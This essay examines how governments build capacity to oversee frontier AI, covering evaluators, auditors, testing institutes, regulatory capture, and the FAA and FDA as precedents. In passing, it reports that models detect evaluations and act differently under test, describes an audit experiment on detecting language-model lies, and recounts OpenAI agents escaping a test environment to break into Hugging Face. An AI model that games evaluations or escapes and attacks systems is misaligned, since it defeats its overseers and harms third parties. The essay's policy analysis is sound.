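# Building the capacity to oversee frontier AI, and who decides what it is for

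## What oversight capacity consists of

Oversight capacity is the staff, tools, access, money and legal powers that let a body examine AI developers and act on what it finds. Governments began to build it in earnest in 2023, when Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models. Other countries followed, and the European Union gave a new office enforcement powers over the makers of general-purpose models. A small field of private evaluators and auditors developed at the same time.

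Most of this effort concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract or plan a chemistry experiment without being built specifically for any of these tasks. The boundary of the frontier is a matter of convention. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a China-convened forum, sets no threshold of size or computing power and includes robots and agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help). Under either definition, a model can drop off the frontier without changing when better ones appear, and tests that suited last year's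 models may reveal little about this year's.

### Tests, audits and the bodies behind them

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, an evaluator might test how far a model can break into a mock company network. The result is a measurement, and deciding whether the model's developer should release it also requires a standard to judge that measurement against.

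In an audit, an auditor examines a developer's claims, practices or systems against a stated standard and reports a judgement. Suppose a company has promised to keep its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, safe from theft. An auditor would read the security records, interview the engineers and report whether the company is keeping its promise. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because risk also comes from models used only in-house and from how its managers make decisions.

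A third-party auditor is neither the developer nor its customer, but the developer often pays for the audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes outside evaluation as typically happening when a company opts in, or when it commissions and pays for the work.

A testing institute is a government body that evaluates models and gives advice, usually without power to compel or punish. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a study by the think tank IAPS, found that the earliest institutes were technical bodies with a clear safety remit and no regulatory powers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute was not responsible for release decisions. A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. Drug companies,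 for example, have to produce evidence of safety to a standard that the regulator sets. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, AI evaluators have instead worked within a voluntary regime and with tests that suit companies better than the public.

A body's mandate is its formally assigned purpose and tasks, together with who assigned them. It may come from a statute, a minister's letter or a contract. A body with a mandate may still be unable to carry it out. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading countries' AI rules, gives an oversight body one score for its mandate, another for its independence and authority, and a third for its resources and expertise.

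### Why a surplus of one part does not make up for another

Bank supervision before 2008 shows that regulators can have legal power and access to information without the expertise to use them. The international capital rules known as Basel II required large banks to disclose their internal risk models, but according to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), regulators lacked the technical capacity to judge whether the models did what the banks claimed. More disclosure would not have solved this problem, though the financial crisis had many other causes. AI regulators face the same difficulty in a tighter labour market. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a finding by the US Government Accountability Office, the congressional spending watchdog, of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise", which the office attributed partly to pay.

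An overseer can lack money even when the law it enforces is strong and popular. The US Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls on AI chips, which have often had bipartisan support in Congress, yet *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the bureau had not received the funding it needed to enforce them. Testing institutes have the opposite problem, a lack of power. A well-staffed institute that relies on developers' goodwill can lose access to unreleased models whenever a developer changes its mind.

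Some parts of oversight capacity can substitute for each other, within limits. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the depth of each network's access to the audited model, the number of queries it could send, and its size (a stand-in for computing power). The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, across 1,650 small classifiers. Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access. The second task was to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or swapped in its answer to another input, and for this access was decisive. The third was to detect lies told by four large language models, where the first step into the model's inner layers mattered most. When the lies were of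 a kind the network had not been trained on, deeper access did not always help, but more computing power still helped.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that when a company refuses an auditor access to a model's internals, the auditor might sometimes negotiate for more queries or computing power instead. That seems right for the fairness task. But this substitution works worst in the swapped-answer task, where the company is cheating, and an overseer most needs a test that works on a company it has reason to distrust. The experiment also assumed skilled researchers and honest cooperation, and more queries would not give an auditor the legal right to see the logs.

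Oversight capacity also includes independence, which has several parts. NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) takes this arrangement as a model for AI and proposes that laboratories pay into a pooled fund so that none of them pays its own examiner. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue that independence takes more than a separate budget. An evaluator also needs freedom of judgement, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts, and these are "not interchangeable". In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computers, funding or model access never got beyond partial independence. Adan and colleagues call this a control gap rather than a lack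 of resources, because more computing credits will not close it if the provider can withdraw them.

Countries have built the easier parts first. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that 16 had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Only six had such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 40 per cent had them for adversarial testing and safety audits. The assessors worked from public documents, so a country with thorough documents may look better prepared than it is.

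### The jobs it can do

When people talk about AI oversight, they usually mean measuring capabilities, but the same staff and machines can also help to set standards, check compliance, enforce the law, respond to incidents, advise ministers and serve national security. All of these jobs cost money, but their other needs differ roughly as follows.

| Job | Needs | Can start without |
|---|---|---|
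| Measure capabilities | Specialists, tests, computing power, access to the model | Legal power, while developers cooperate |
| Set standards | Specialists, independence from the firms | Access to any one unreleased model |
| Check compliance | A stated standard, specialists, access to records and staff, independence | Legal power, if the developer has consented |
| Enforce | Legal power, lawyers and specialists, evidence, independence | Its own test laboratory, if it can commission one |
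| Respond to incidents | Specialists on call, fast access to logs and people, a duty on firms to report | A finished standard |
| Advise ministers | Specialists, recent findings, independence | Legal power |
| Serve national security | Specialists with security clearance, secret knowledge, tests, access to the model | Published results |

Specialists appear in every row, which helps to explain why governments so often start by hiring. Legal power is essential in fewer rows, but where it is needed, nothing else can replace it. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run national-security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, a private evaluator can't check whether a model gives away a weapons secret without knowing the secret.

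### One release, from internal testing to public use

Larkfield, an invented company, has just trained a model called Heron and plans to sell it in eight weeks. Its engineers already use Heron to write code. In its published safety policy, Larkfield promises not to release a model that gives serious help with cyberattacks unless safeguards reliably block such requests.

An evaluator arrives while the developer is still testing Heron internally. She asks for a version with its safeguards off, to find out what it can do, and another with them on, to attack them. She also asks for a large allowance of queries and some access to the model's internals, because a model may behave differently under test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that frontier models detect evaluations with up to 80 per cent accuracy. If she is prudent, she gets all this in writing first. *Embedded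 Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights, the handling of confidential information, independence and legal protection before the work begins, partly so that the developer can't narrow the access in response to unfavourable findings.

Suppose she finds that Heron without its safeguards breaks into a mock network in four out of ten attempts, and that two days of work are enough to defeat those safeguards. She can tell Larkfield, and the public if her contract allows it, but she can't delay the release.

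An auditor compares her results with the safety policy. He asks for the minutes of the meeting where managers judged the safeguards good enough, the records of how staff use Heron in-house, and interviews with anyone who objected. The more he has to take on trust, the less a reader should rely on his verdict. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for this. At the lower levels the auditor relies on what the company supplies, and at the highest he can rule out serious deception by the company. They concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible. So Heron's auditor can report, with stated reservations, that Larkfield is about to break its own policy. The board would see his full report, and the public would see a shortened one. Heron might have passed if the policy had promised less, even if the model was dangerous. His verdict may no longer apply when Larkfield updates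 the model the following month.

The regulator can require the test results, the audit and Larkfield's reasons, which the other two had to request. If the statute allows it, the regulator can also order stronger safeguards before the sale or fine the company afterward. If it has its own specialists, it can rerun the network test. Otherwise, like the bank supervisors, it will have extensive documentation about a model it cannot judge.

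Larkfield releases Heron anyway. Three months later, an agent running on Heron breaks into another firm's servers. The evaluator can investigate if Larkfield invites her, and the auditor can withdraw his opinion. Only the regulator can demand the logs, and only if the law covers this kind of event.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. Nothing in their account suggests that the researchers lacked skill, but they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. No law required the breach to be reported, because California's incident rule did not cover this type of breach.

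### What the capacity is for, and who decided

Larkfield could use the evaluator's finding about Heron to fix its safeguards, and a regulator could use it to delay the sale. A minister might take it as proof that the national industry is ahead, and a security service might want the version of Heron without safeguards for itself. The evaluator's skills, mock network and computers would be the same in every case, and whoever sets the mandate chooses among these uses.

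The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, accepts in its guidance that legislators may keep a regulator's goals broad when a field is changing fast, but says the regulator's objectives and discretion should still be clearly defined. Much AI oversight has no legislator to define them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns that when evaluation goes ahead on developers' terms, its purpose narrows to what they want from it. That purpose may then be set in a contract that the public never sees, or in a list of seven questions. Any body that oversees frontier AI, however good its staff and tests, should therefore be asked what its capacity is for and who decided that.

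## Is capacity worth building whatever it is used for?

A government might answer that the purpose can wait. Whether it later decides to license frontier models, protect consumers from them or keep them out of hostile hands, it will need people who understand them, so it may as well start hiring. This is the neutrality claim, the view that oversight capacity is good to build whichever legitimate oversight goal it ends up serving. In full, the argument runs:

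1. Every plausible goal of AI oversight needs expert staff and access to models and companies.
2. The right goal is uncertain, and so is the goal that future governments will choose.
3. Staff and access take years to build, so a government that waits for certainty will start too late.
4. Governments should therefore build the capacity first and settle the goal afterward.

The three premises are mostly sound. Every oversight job needs specialists, although people who write standards or advise ministers need less access than evaluators do. But the conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that no later use of the capacity will do enough harm to cancel out the good. The word "legitimate" in the definition makes this assumption easy to miss. A supporter of the claim can exclude bad uses by definition, but a future minister could still put the capacity to those uses.

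Caputo (2025) argues for building capacity early in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text, and many rules for frontier AI assume that more pretraining makes a model more capable. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. When Caputo wrote, companies were reportedly gaining less from larger pretraining runs and were improving their models in other ways, such as letting them compute for longer before answering. A threshold based on training can miss these improvements. Caputo considers regulating data, computing power or algorithms instead, and finds drawbacks in each.

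A skilled staff can adapt when the technology changes. Caputo wants regulators to forecast technical change, test each step between a model's capability and an actual harm, and automate their tests so they can cover many small developers. He writes that greater capacity "comes with risks of abuse but is probably fundamental" to any regime that can keep up with the technology. He is concerned that a government could monitor in detail how people use a technology that much of their lives may soon depend on.

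Caputo is mainly uncertain about where the next dangerous capability will come from. The neutrality claim applies his reasoning to uncertainty about goals, where that reasoning is weaker. Staff who can test one kind of model can usually learn to test another. But if the goal changes, they may do their work just as well and still leave the public worse off.

### Ability apart from ends

Political scientists have had this argument about the state as a whole. In *What Is Governance?*, Fukuyama (2013) complained that his colleagues studied the institutions that check power, such as elections and courts, and neglected the ones that use it. He defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic, so a dictatorship can govern better than a democracy. In his account, politicians set the goals, and the quality of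 governance depends on how well officials carry them out.

Fukuyama proposed measuring capacity, meaning officials' resources and professional skill, and autonomy, meaning the freedom politicians give them to do the job. He refused to measure results because they depend on so much else. For example, the Coleman Report, an American study from the 1960s, found that pupils' friends and families affected their education much more than anything the public sector contributed. An AI testing institute would be just as hard to judge by results, since a year without a disaster may have nothing to do with its work.

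In Fukuyama's scheme, officials need enough autonomy to use their judgement, but with too much they begin to choose the goals themselves. Imperial Germany and pre-war Japan had excellent military bureaucracies, which took control of foreign policy from the politicians. Fukuyama set no such limit on capacity, writing of his chart of the two that "one always wants to move up the Y-axis to higher capacity." This applies the neutrality claim to the whole state. But his German and Japanese cases are hard to reconcile with that claim, because less capable armies with the same freedom would have done less damage.

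The political scientist Bo Rothstein pointed out that it is far from clear that a state is better governed if its concentration-camp guards are ruthlessly efficient than if they take bribes. In *What Is Quality of Government?*, Rothstein and Teorell instead proposed measuring quality of government by the impartiality of the institutions that exercise public authority. Rothstein (2013), in *The Three Worlds of Governance*, left administrative capacity out of the definition because it is one of the things he wanted impartiality to explain.

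Fukuyama replied that once the measure includes goals, it is hard to know where to stop. Someone who opposed the invasion of Iraq, for example, might have to call the US military a low-quality organisation. He also argued that requiring impartiality doesn't rule out the guards, since a guard who kills everyone on his list is more impartial than one who spares those who pay. He thought the extreme case was a distraction, because nearly all governments want schooling, health and public safety, and a practical measure of competence is enough for these. Many of his critics were not satisfied. *Fukuyama on measuring governance* (Voeten, 2013) reports two common complaints, that he had no account of what good governance should look like and that he ignored governance by private bodies. The second complaint matters for AI because companies and private evaluators do much of the testing.

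Fukuyama's reply protects the neutrality claim to the extent that AI oversight, like schooling, has a goal almost everyone shares, which it does up to a point. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts in 17 interviews what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the next most common answer, beneficial use, came up in only seven. The full list had 14 goals, including innovation and competitiveness, which can conflict with caution.

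Fukuyama also borrowed an idea from the sociologist Michael Mann. In *The Autonomous Power of the State*, Mann (1984) distinguished despotic power, which rulers can use without negotiating with society, from infrastructural power, the ability to carry out decisions throughout society. An absolute monarch could have a subject killed but had little means of finding out what that subject earned. A modern democracy can tax workers' wages before they receive them but needs a court to imprison them. Fukuyama was interested in infrastructural power, and oversight capacity is a form of it, since it lets a state see inside companies when it could otherwise only make demands of them.

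*Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), a study of the United States, warns that infrastructural power can come to serve despotic ends, especially in wartime. Even a despotic government can't use AI companies' logs against its citizens if the state has never learned to read them.

### Choosing what to measure

A 2023 article in *Science* bears on the first premise. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar, a philosopher, and Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, wrote that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate, even as governments and companies were using it to set their research priorities. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which Lazar describes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as placing the risks of an AI system within the wider social systems it is part of.

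The difference affects whom a government hires. It needs biologists, the model and a secure room to find out whether the model helps with building a pathogen. Finding out whether rental agents who use the model turn away more tenants of one race takes housing records, statisticians, lawyers and perhaps a year. The first premise is true of both tasks, since both require expertise. But staff recruited for the pathogen test can't do much to investigate the treatment of tenants, so the government has picked a goal by the time it advertises the jobs.

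Metrics can narrow a goal in the same way. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, although it is a tiny part of the problem. A company that scores well on such a metric may have done nothing about its effect on jobs or inequality.

People on the other side of the dispute also think the choice of subject matters. In a March 2024 Semafor news report, *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the venture capitalist Mike Solana complained of a "purposeful confusion of terms" between threats to human civilisation and the diversity of AI-generated pictures. He and Nelson would disagree about almost everything an institute should test, but neither treats the choice as neutral.

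The best reply is to make the oversight body broad. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that people should judge all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits, without drawing arbitrary lines between catastrophic risks and older concerns such as bias and privacy. A government could follow this advice by hiring across disciplines and keeping part of the budget unassigned. Some capacity would serve any of these goals, including engineers who run large models, computers, and agreements under which companies grant access. That is a good reason to build a common core, but someone still has to decide which merits count for more when the unassigned money runs out, and the claim that capacity is neutral does not help with that decision.

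### What the same people could do elsewhere

Lazar and Nelson noted that in 2023 Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. At the same time, the large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. This shows how an institution can expand its work on safety in one sense of the word while shrinking it in another, though it doesn't prove that the cuts funded the research.

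People are the scarcer resource for governments. If only a few dozen good machine-learning engineers will accept a public salary, each one who tests frontier models for cyberattack skills is unavailable to the financial regulator and the housing department. That can leave existing rules unenforced. A grantmaker told Wei and colleagues that Facebook's platform had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements, and that technology companies had broken old rules for as long as ten years because enforcers neither understood what was happening nor had the capacity to act. Those rules already had a settled purpose and a legal basis, but enforcers lacked a few people who knew how the advertising system worked.

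A defender of the neutrality claim can say that the jobs complement each other. Caputo describes frontier regulation as usually an addition to the rules for particular sectors, so a central team can deal with the few models that everyone builds on while sector regulators keep to what they know. One team's tools and findings could then serve a dozen regulators. This works if the central team has time for the others. Fukuyama argues that Amtrak, the American passenger rail company, could be profitable and efficient if Congress did not also make it serve thinly populated rural areas. A testing institute that must serve security agencies, consumer regulators and the trade ministry at once may become inefficient in the same way, or may quietly favour whichever of them presses it hardest.

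### When the next government takes over

In Fukuyama's account, a bureaucracy has no authority to define its own mandate. Politicians define it, and later politicians can redefine it, as they have for the US federal institute, which has had several mandates. The people who build oversight capacity therefore hand it to successors whose aims they can't know.

Tyranny is one danger, and pressure from interest groups is another. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI threatens the income of many organised groups, including universities, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies. Any of them might try to influence a central AI regulator. For example, a professional body could ask it to treat competent legal advice from a chatbot as a hazard, and a regulator with a good test for such advice would be better able to do so.

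Supporters can reply that a government bent on misuse will build or buy the tools anyway. Refusing to create a public testing body would then do little to stop bad governments and would deprive good ones of something they need. Professional training may also help prevent misuse because, as Fukuyama observes, it usually teaches people to put public goals above their own advantage. Staff with such norms may refuse an improper order or resign over it.

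The first part of this reply contradicts the neutrality claim's third premise. If capacity takes years to build, a government that inherits none can't do much harm with it for years, and may be out of office by then. A delay that seriously hinders good governments would hinder bad ones too. The argument holds only for capacity that a bad government could acquire quickly, for example by contracting with a private firm. Professional norms are real, but they did not stop the German and Japanese officers.

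### Capture by industry

Regulatory capture happens when money, staff movement, information or ideas steer a regulator toward the interests of the firms it oversees. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms welcome strict rules because these keep new competitors out. Later scholars added cases in which firms win weak rules or lax enforcement. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes a definition by Ernesto Dal Bó that covers any process by which special interests affect any form of state intervention. Wei and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a policy must harm the public interest and result from industry influence, so a company that persuades a regulator to do something sensible has not captured it.

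AI seems prone to regulatory capture because the technology moves fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more about their products than officials do. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, policymakers who recognise their own ignorance look for experts and find them at the dominant companies, which have a stake in what the experts advise.

Wei and colleagues studied how such influence works in practice. In January and February 2024 the first author held 17 online interviews, of 40 to 60 minutes each, with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were in the United States, with three interviews in EU civil society and one in Britain. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer asked about the goals of regulation and the companies' aims, then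 showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two other authors independently coded the transcripts.

Agenda-setting, or influencing which questions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the interviews. One example is presenting any regulation as a defeat in a race with China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academia in 10, and the withholding or selective release of information in nine. The media and the status of technology executives each came up in seven. Most experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation to affect competition, and one of them thought that talk of regulatory barriers made little sense when a single training run costs billions of dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes a central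 regulator, likewise finds that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors.

Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The study can't settle this, because its sample was small and partly drawn from the authors' contacts, the prepared table may have prompted some of the answers, and nobody was yet enforcing a law on general-purpose AI. Its counts show how many experts raised each form of influence, not how much that influence changed policy. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, later catalogued 249 instances of capture mechanisms and described the situation as an emergency. It too found influence over ideas and narratives among the most common kinds, along with the evasion of existing law.

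The important question for the neutrality claim is whether more capacity makes capture more or less likely. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, along with independent funding, as a remedy for capture, but their interviews also contain evidence that such expertise could make it more likely. A former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical staff are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. The staffer also said that companies, like the military when someone questions its strategy, prefer to argue over technical details, where they have more facts than anyone else. Companies sometimes pay for technical posts in government, and they also hire away the officials who wrote the rules. Lending staff between companies and regulators builds skill, but von Knebel warns in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila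 that it also raises concerns about capture.

Defenders of building capacity regardless of its use argue that a competent regulator is harder to capture than an ignorant one, because it can at least check what a company says. This argument holds when the public pays for the expertise and can keep it. Where industry supplies the staff or the fees, as it has in aviation and medicines, a larger regulator may simply have more ties to the firms.

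Capture also poses a logical problem for anyone who wants to choose the goal later. Under the definition Wei and colleagues use, observers can recognise capture only if they know what the public interest is, and the experts named 14 versions of it. If a testing institute with no settled goal gradually starts doing what developers find useful, nobody can show that it has been captured.

### Testing without power

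Fukuyama noted that a bureaucracy can recruit strictly on merit and still be extremely poor at getting things done, because recruiting on merit doesn't give it the power to enforce. A well-staffed AI testing institute without that power may do harm if its existence persuades people that someone is in charge. A think-tank leader told Wei and colleagues that companies make voluntary commitments partly to prove to policymakers that they put some thought into how they build the technology, and that firms selectively share examples of responsible conduct to suggest that there is less need for regulation. A company could make the same use of the news that a government laboratory had tested its model, even if the laboratory found serious faults and the company released the model anyway. How much such news reassures the public is unknown, since Wei and colleagues interviewed experts, not voters.

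Testing is useful even when the tester has no legal powers. A developer may fix a fault once it knows about it, and legislators can write better rules if someone has already learned what the tests can measure. Regulators with powers but no skill would repeat the failure of bank supervisors before 2008, so on this view the institute should come before the law.

The law may not follow, however. In early 2025 Caputo expected a British bill on frontier AI within weeks, building on the country's testing institute. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no such bill. An institute can reduce the risk of false comfort by publishing what it could not test and what the developer did about its findings. But an institute that depends on the developer's goodwill for access to its next model has a reason to leave both out.

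### A hundred specialists and three goals

The objections about cost and later misuse depend partly on arithmetic. In this invented example, a government is deciding whether to hire 100 specialists to examine frontier models, and a later government will choose the specialists' main goal. The payoffs are in arbitrary units of public benefit, after subtracting salaries.

| What the specialists end up doing | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
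|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dangerous capabilities before release | 50% | +60 | +30 |
| Enforcing consumer and discrimination law | 30% | +20 | +6 |
| Searching people's AI conversations for critics of the government | 20% | −100 | −20 |
| Expected value | | | +16 |

The expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability, is positive, so hiring looks worthwhile even though one of the three outcomes is terrible. The two good goals have an average payoff of 45. If *p* is the probability of surveillance and *H* is the harm it does, and the good goals keep their relative odds, the expected value is 45(1 − *p*) − *pH*. When *H* is 100, this is positive as long as *p* is below about 31 per cent. When *p* is 20 per cent, it is positive as long as *H* is below 180.

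A positive expected value isn't enough to justify the new body if the specialists could do more good elsewhere. Suppose the same 100 people would produce a benefit of 10 in existing regulators, with no risk of surveillance. The new body is then the better choice only if *p* is below about 24 per cent. At 25 per cent its expected value is still positive, at 8.75, but the government should send the specialists to the regulators.

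Hiring 200 people would not rescue a bad bet. If every payoff doubles, so does any expected loss.

Much of the neutrality claim's appeal comes from treating capacity as an option, which its owner can use or leave alone. If the government that hires the specialists could also choose their goal, it would refuse to use them for surveillance, so the −100 would become zero and the expected value would rise from 16 to 36. Leaving that choice to someone else therefore lowers the expected value by 20.

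Legal limits can recover some of the lost value. Suppose a law bars the body from holding the conversations of identifiable users and lets a court stop any breach. The law cuts the probability of surveillance from 20 to 10 per cent and the harm from 100 to 40, but the extra procedure reduces the payoff from the good goals by a tenth. The expected value is now about 32, twice what it was without the law. If a later government can repeal the law at once, the protection is gone but the procedure has still slowed the useful work, and the expected value falls to about 12. On these numbers, the law is worth passing if its chance of surviving is above a threshold slightly below one in five.

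Some limits are harder to undo than others. If the body has never collected the conversations or built a system to search them, a later government can repeal the law quickly but will still have to build the system.

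## Aviation and medicines: regulators that relied on industry staff and money

Two US regulators have for decades relied on industry to fill gaps in their capacity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do part of that work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, charges drug companies fees that pay for many of its reviewers. Both agencies had a clear purpose long before they began to rely on industry, so they are a good test of whether extra staff simply do more of a regulator's existing job.

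### How a manufacturer's employees do the FAA's work

Before an airliner can carry passengers, the FAA has to find that its design meets a long list of detailed safety rules. Few people outside the manufacturer know the design well enough to check this. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, which Congress mandated, the FAA can authorise a company to do some of the checking itself. The process runs roughly as follows:

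1. The manufacturer applies for a certificate and proposes a plan. The plan lists the rules that apply and the test or analysis that will show the design meets each one.
2. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to leave to a special unit inside the company.
3. The company's engineers design the aircraft, run the tests and write up the results.
4. Employees in the special unit review those results on the FAA's behalf. If they are satisfied, they find that the design complies with the rule.
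5. FAA engineers make the remaining findings and supervise the unit, and the FAA issues the certificate.

An employee in the unit is accountable to the FAA for her findings, but the company pays her salary. At Boeing, the unit's lead administrator was a company vice president, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Congress and the FAA set the safety goal for this work, but Boeing set the production schedule and decided what the aircraft must offer customers.

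### What failed in the 737 MAX

In March 2017 the FAA certified the first 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft that dated from 1967. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators focused on flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor activated it.

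Delegation was only one of the causes. House committee staff investigated for 18 months, received about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the main factors they identified include production pressure, faulty design assumptions and a "culture of concealment". They treated the conflict of interest of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA as a separate factor.

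Some of the failures were bad engineering. Boeing let MCAS depend on one sensor and assumed that pilots would react quickly if the software activated by mistake. The House committee found that the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. If the FAA had delegated nothing, government engineers might have caught these errors, but they would have needed to understand the system better than the chief project engineer did.

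Boeing also withheld information. It wanted pilots of earlier 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, and a prominent new flight-control system would have put that at risk. According to House findings quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down its novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. Boeing did not tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. A company can hide test results from government engineers too, although an agency with more engineers might have asked for the data.

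Delegation failed because the FAA handed over work without keeping enough expertise to understand it. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft models, and communication gaps made the problem worse. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) adds that the agency was still short of engineering resources and still did not thoroughly oversee the Boeing employees who approved designs.

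More engineers would not have solved everything, because FAA managers sometimes overruled the technical experts they already had. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports this in its summary of the House findings. The committee's examples concerned rudder cables and lightning protection, not MCAS.

The House committee blamed regulatory capture for the FAA's weak oversight. Democratic staff wrote its report, and the Inspector General used milder language, but both inquiries found that an aircraft could go through the approved process and still be dangerous. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe, and people died," said Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, as Good Morning America reported.

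### Keeping delegation but changing its terms

Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, rejected the idea that the certification system was broken, though he conceded that it could improve. Delegation is defensible because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA would need a very large staff to repeat all their work. The House committee acknowledged that aviation safety had advanced significantly over the previous two decades, when the FAA delegated a great deal. That record counts against the view that delegation is inherently reckless, though it doesn't prove that delegation made flying safer.

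Congress kept the delegation system but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act requires the FAA to approve each person a company picks for its delegated unit, and it forbids company managers to interfere with that person's work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond before it delegates findings on critical features of an airliner's design.

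These provisions match the different failures fairly well. Disclosure addresses concealment, the rules on approval and interference address the conflict of interest, and the check on assumptions addresses one kind of design error. But none of them gives the FAA more engineers, whom it needs to approve people and check assumptions.

Two months after the law passed, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General was still unsure that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's delegated unit, where employees had reported undue pressure. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the office's audit. The audit came too early to judge the new law, which DeFazio was still urging the FAA to implement "without delay" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2021).

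### Fees in return for deadlines

The FDA's problem was that it reviewed new drugs slowly. Taxpayers alone paid for these reviews until 1992, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide to drug approval for emergency physicians, and the median approval in 1987 took 29 months. Critics complained more about these delays than about the drugs the agency rejected. People with serious diseases were waiting for treatments, and companies were losing sales.

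The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviews. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the law as a bargain between the agency, Congress and interest groups. The FDA got money for staff, and companies and patients were to get faster decisions.

The 1992 scheme gave the FDA 12 months after a company submitted an ordinary new drug to review it, and six months for a priority drug, one that promised a significant improvement or treated a condition with no satisfactory therapy. In 1997 the limit for ordinary drugs fell to ten months. The FDA had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff. A drug that had missed its deadline could no longer count toward the target, so the agency had less reason to hurry with it.

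The FDA could meet a deadline without approving the drug, by refusing it or sending the application back. After a 2008 study linked deadlines to safety problems, the agency said it "won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

The FDA and the companies negotiate every five years. The agency says these negotiations cover its fees and performance goals, which Congress approves. Before Congress drafts each renewal, the FDA sets out what it will do for the money in a "commitment letter", according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. The current agreement expires on 30 September 2027. If Congress hasn't renewed the law by then, the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees.

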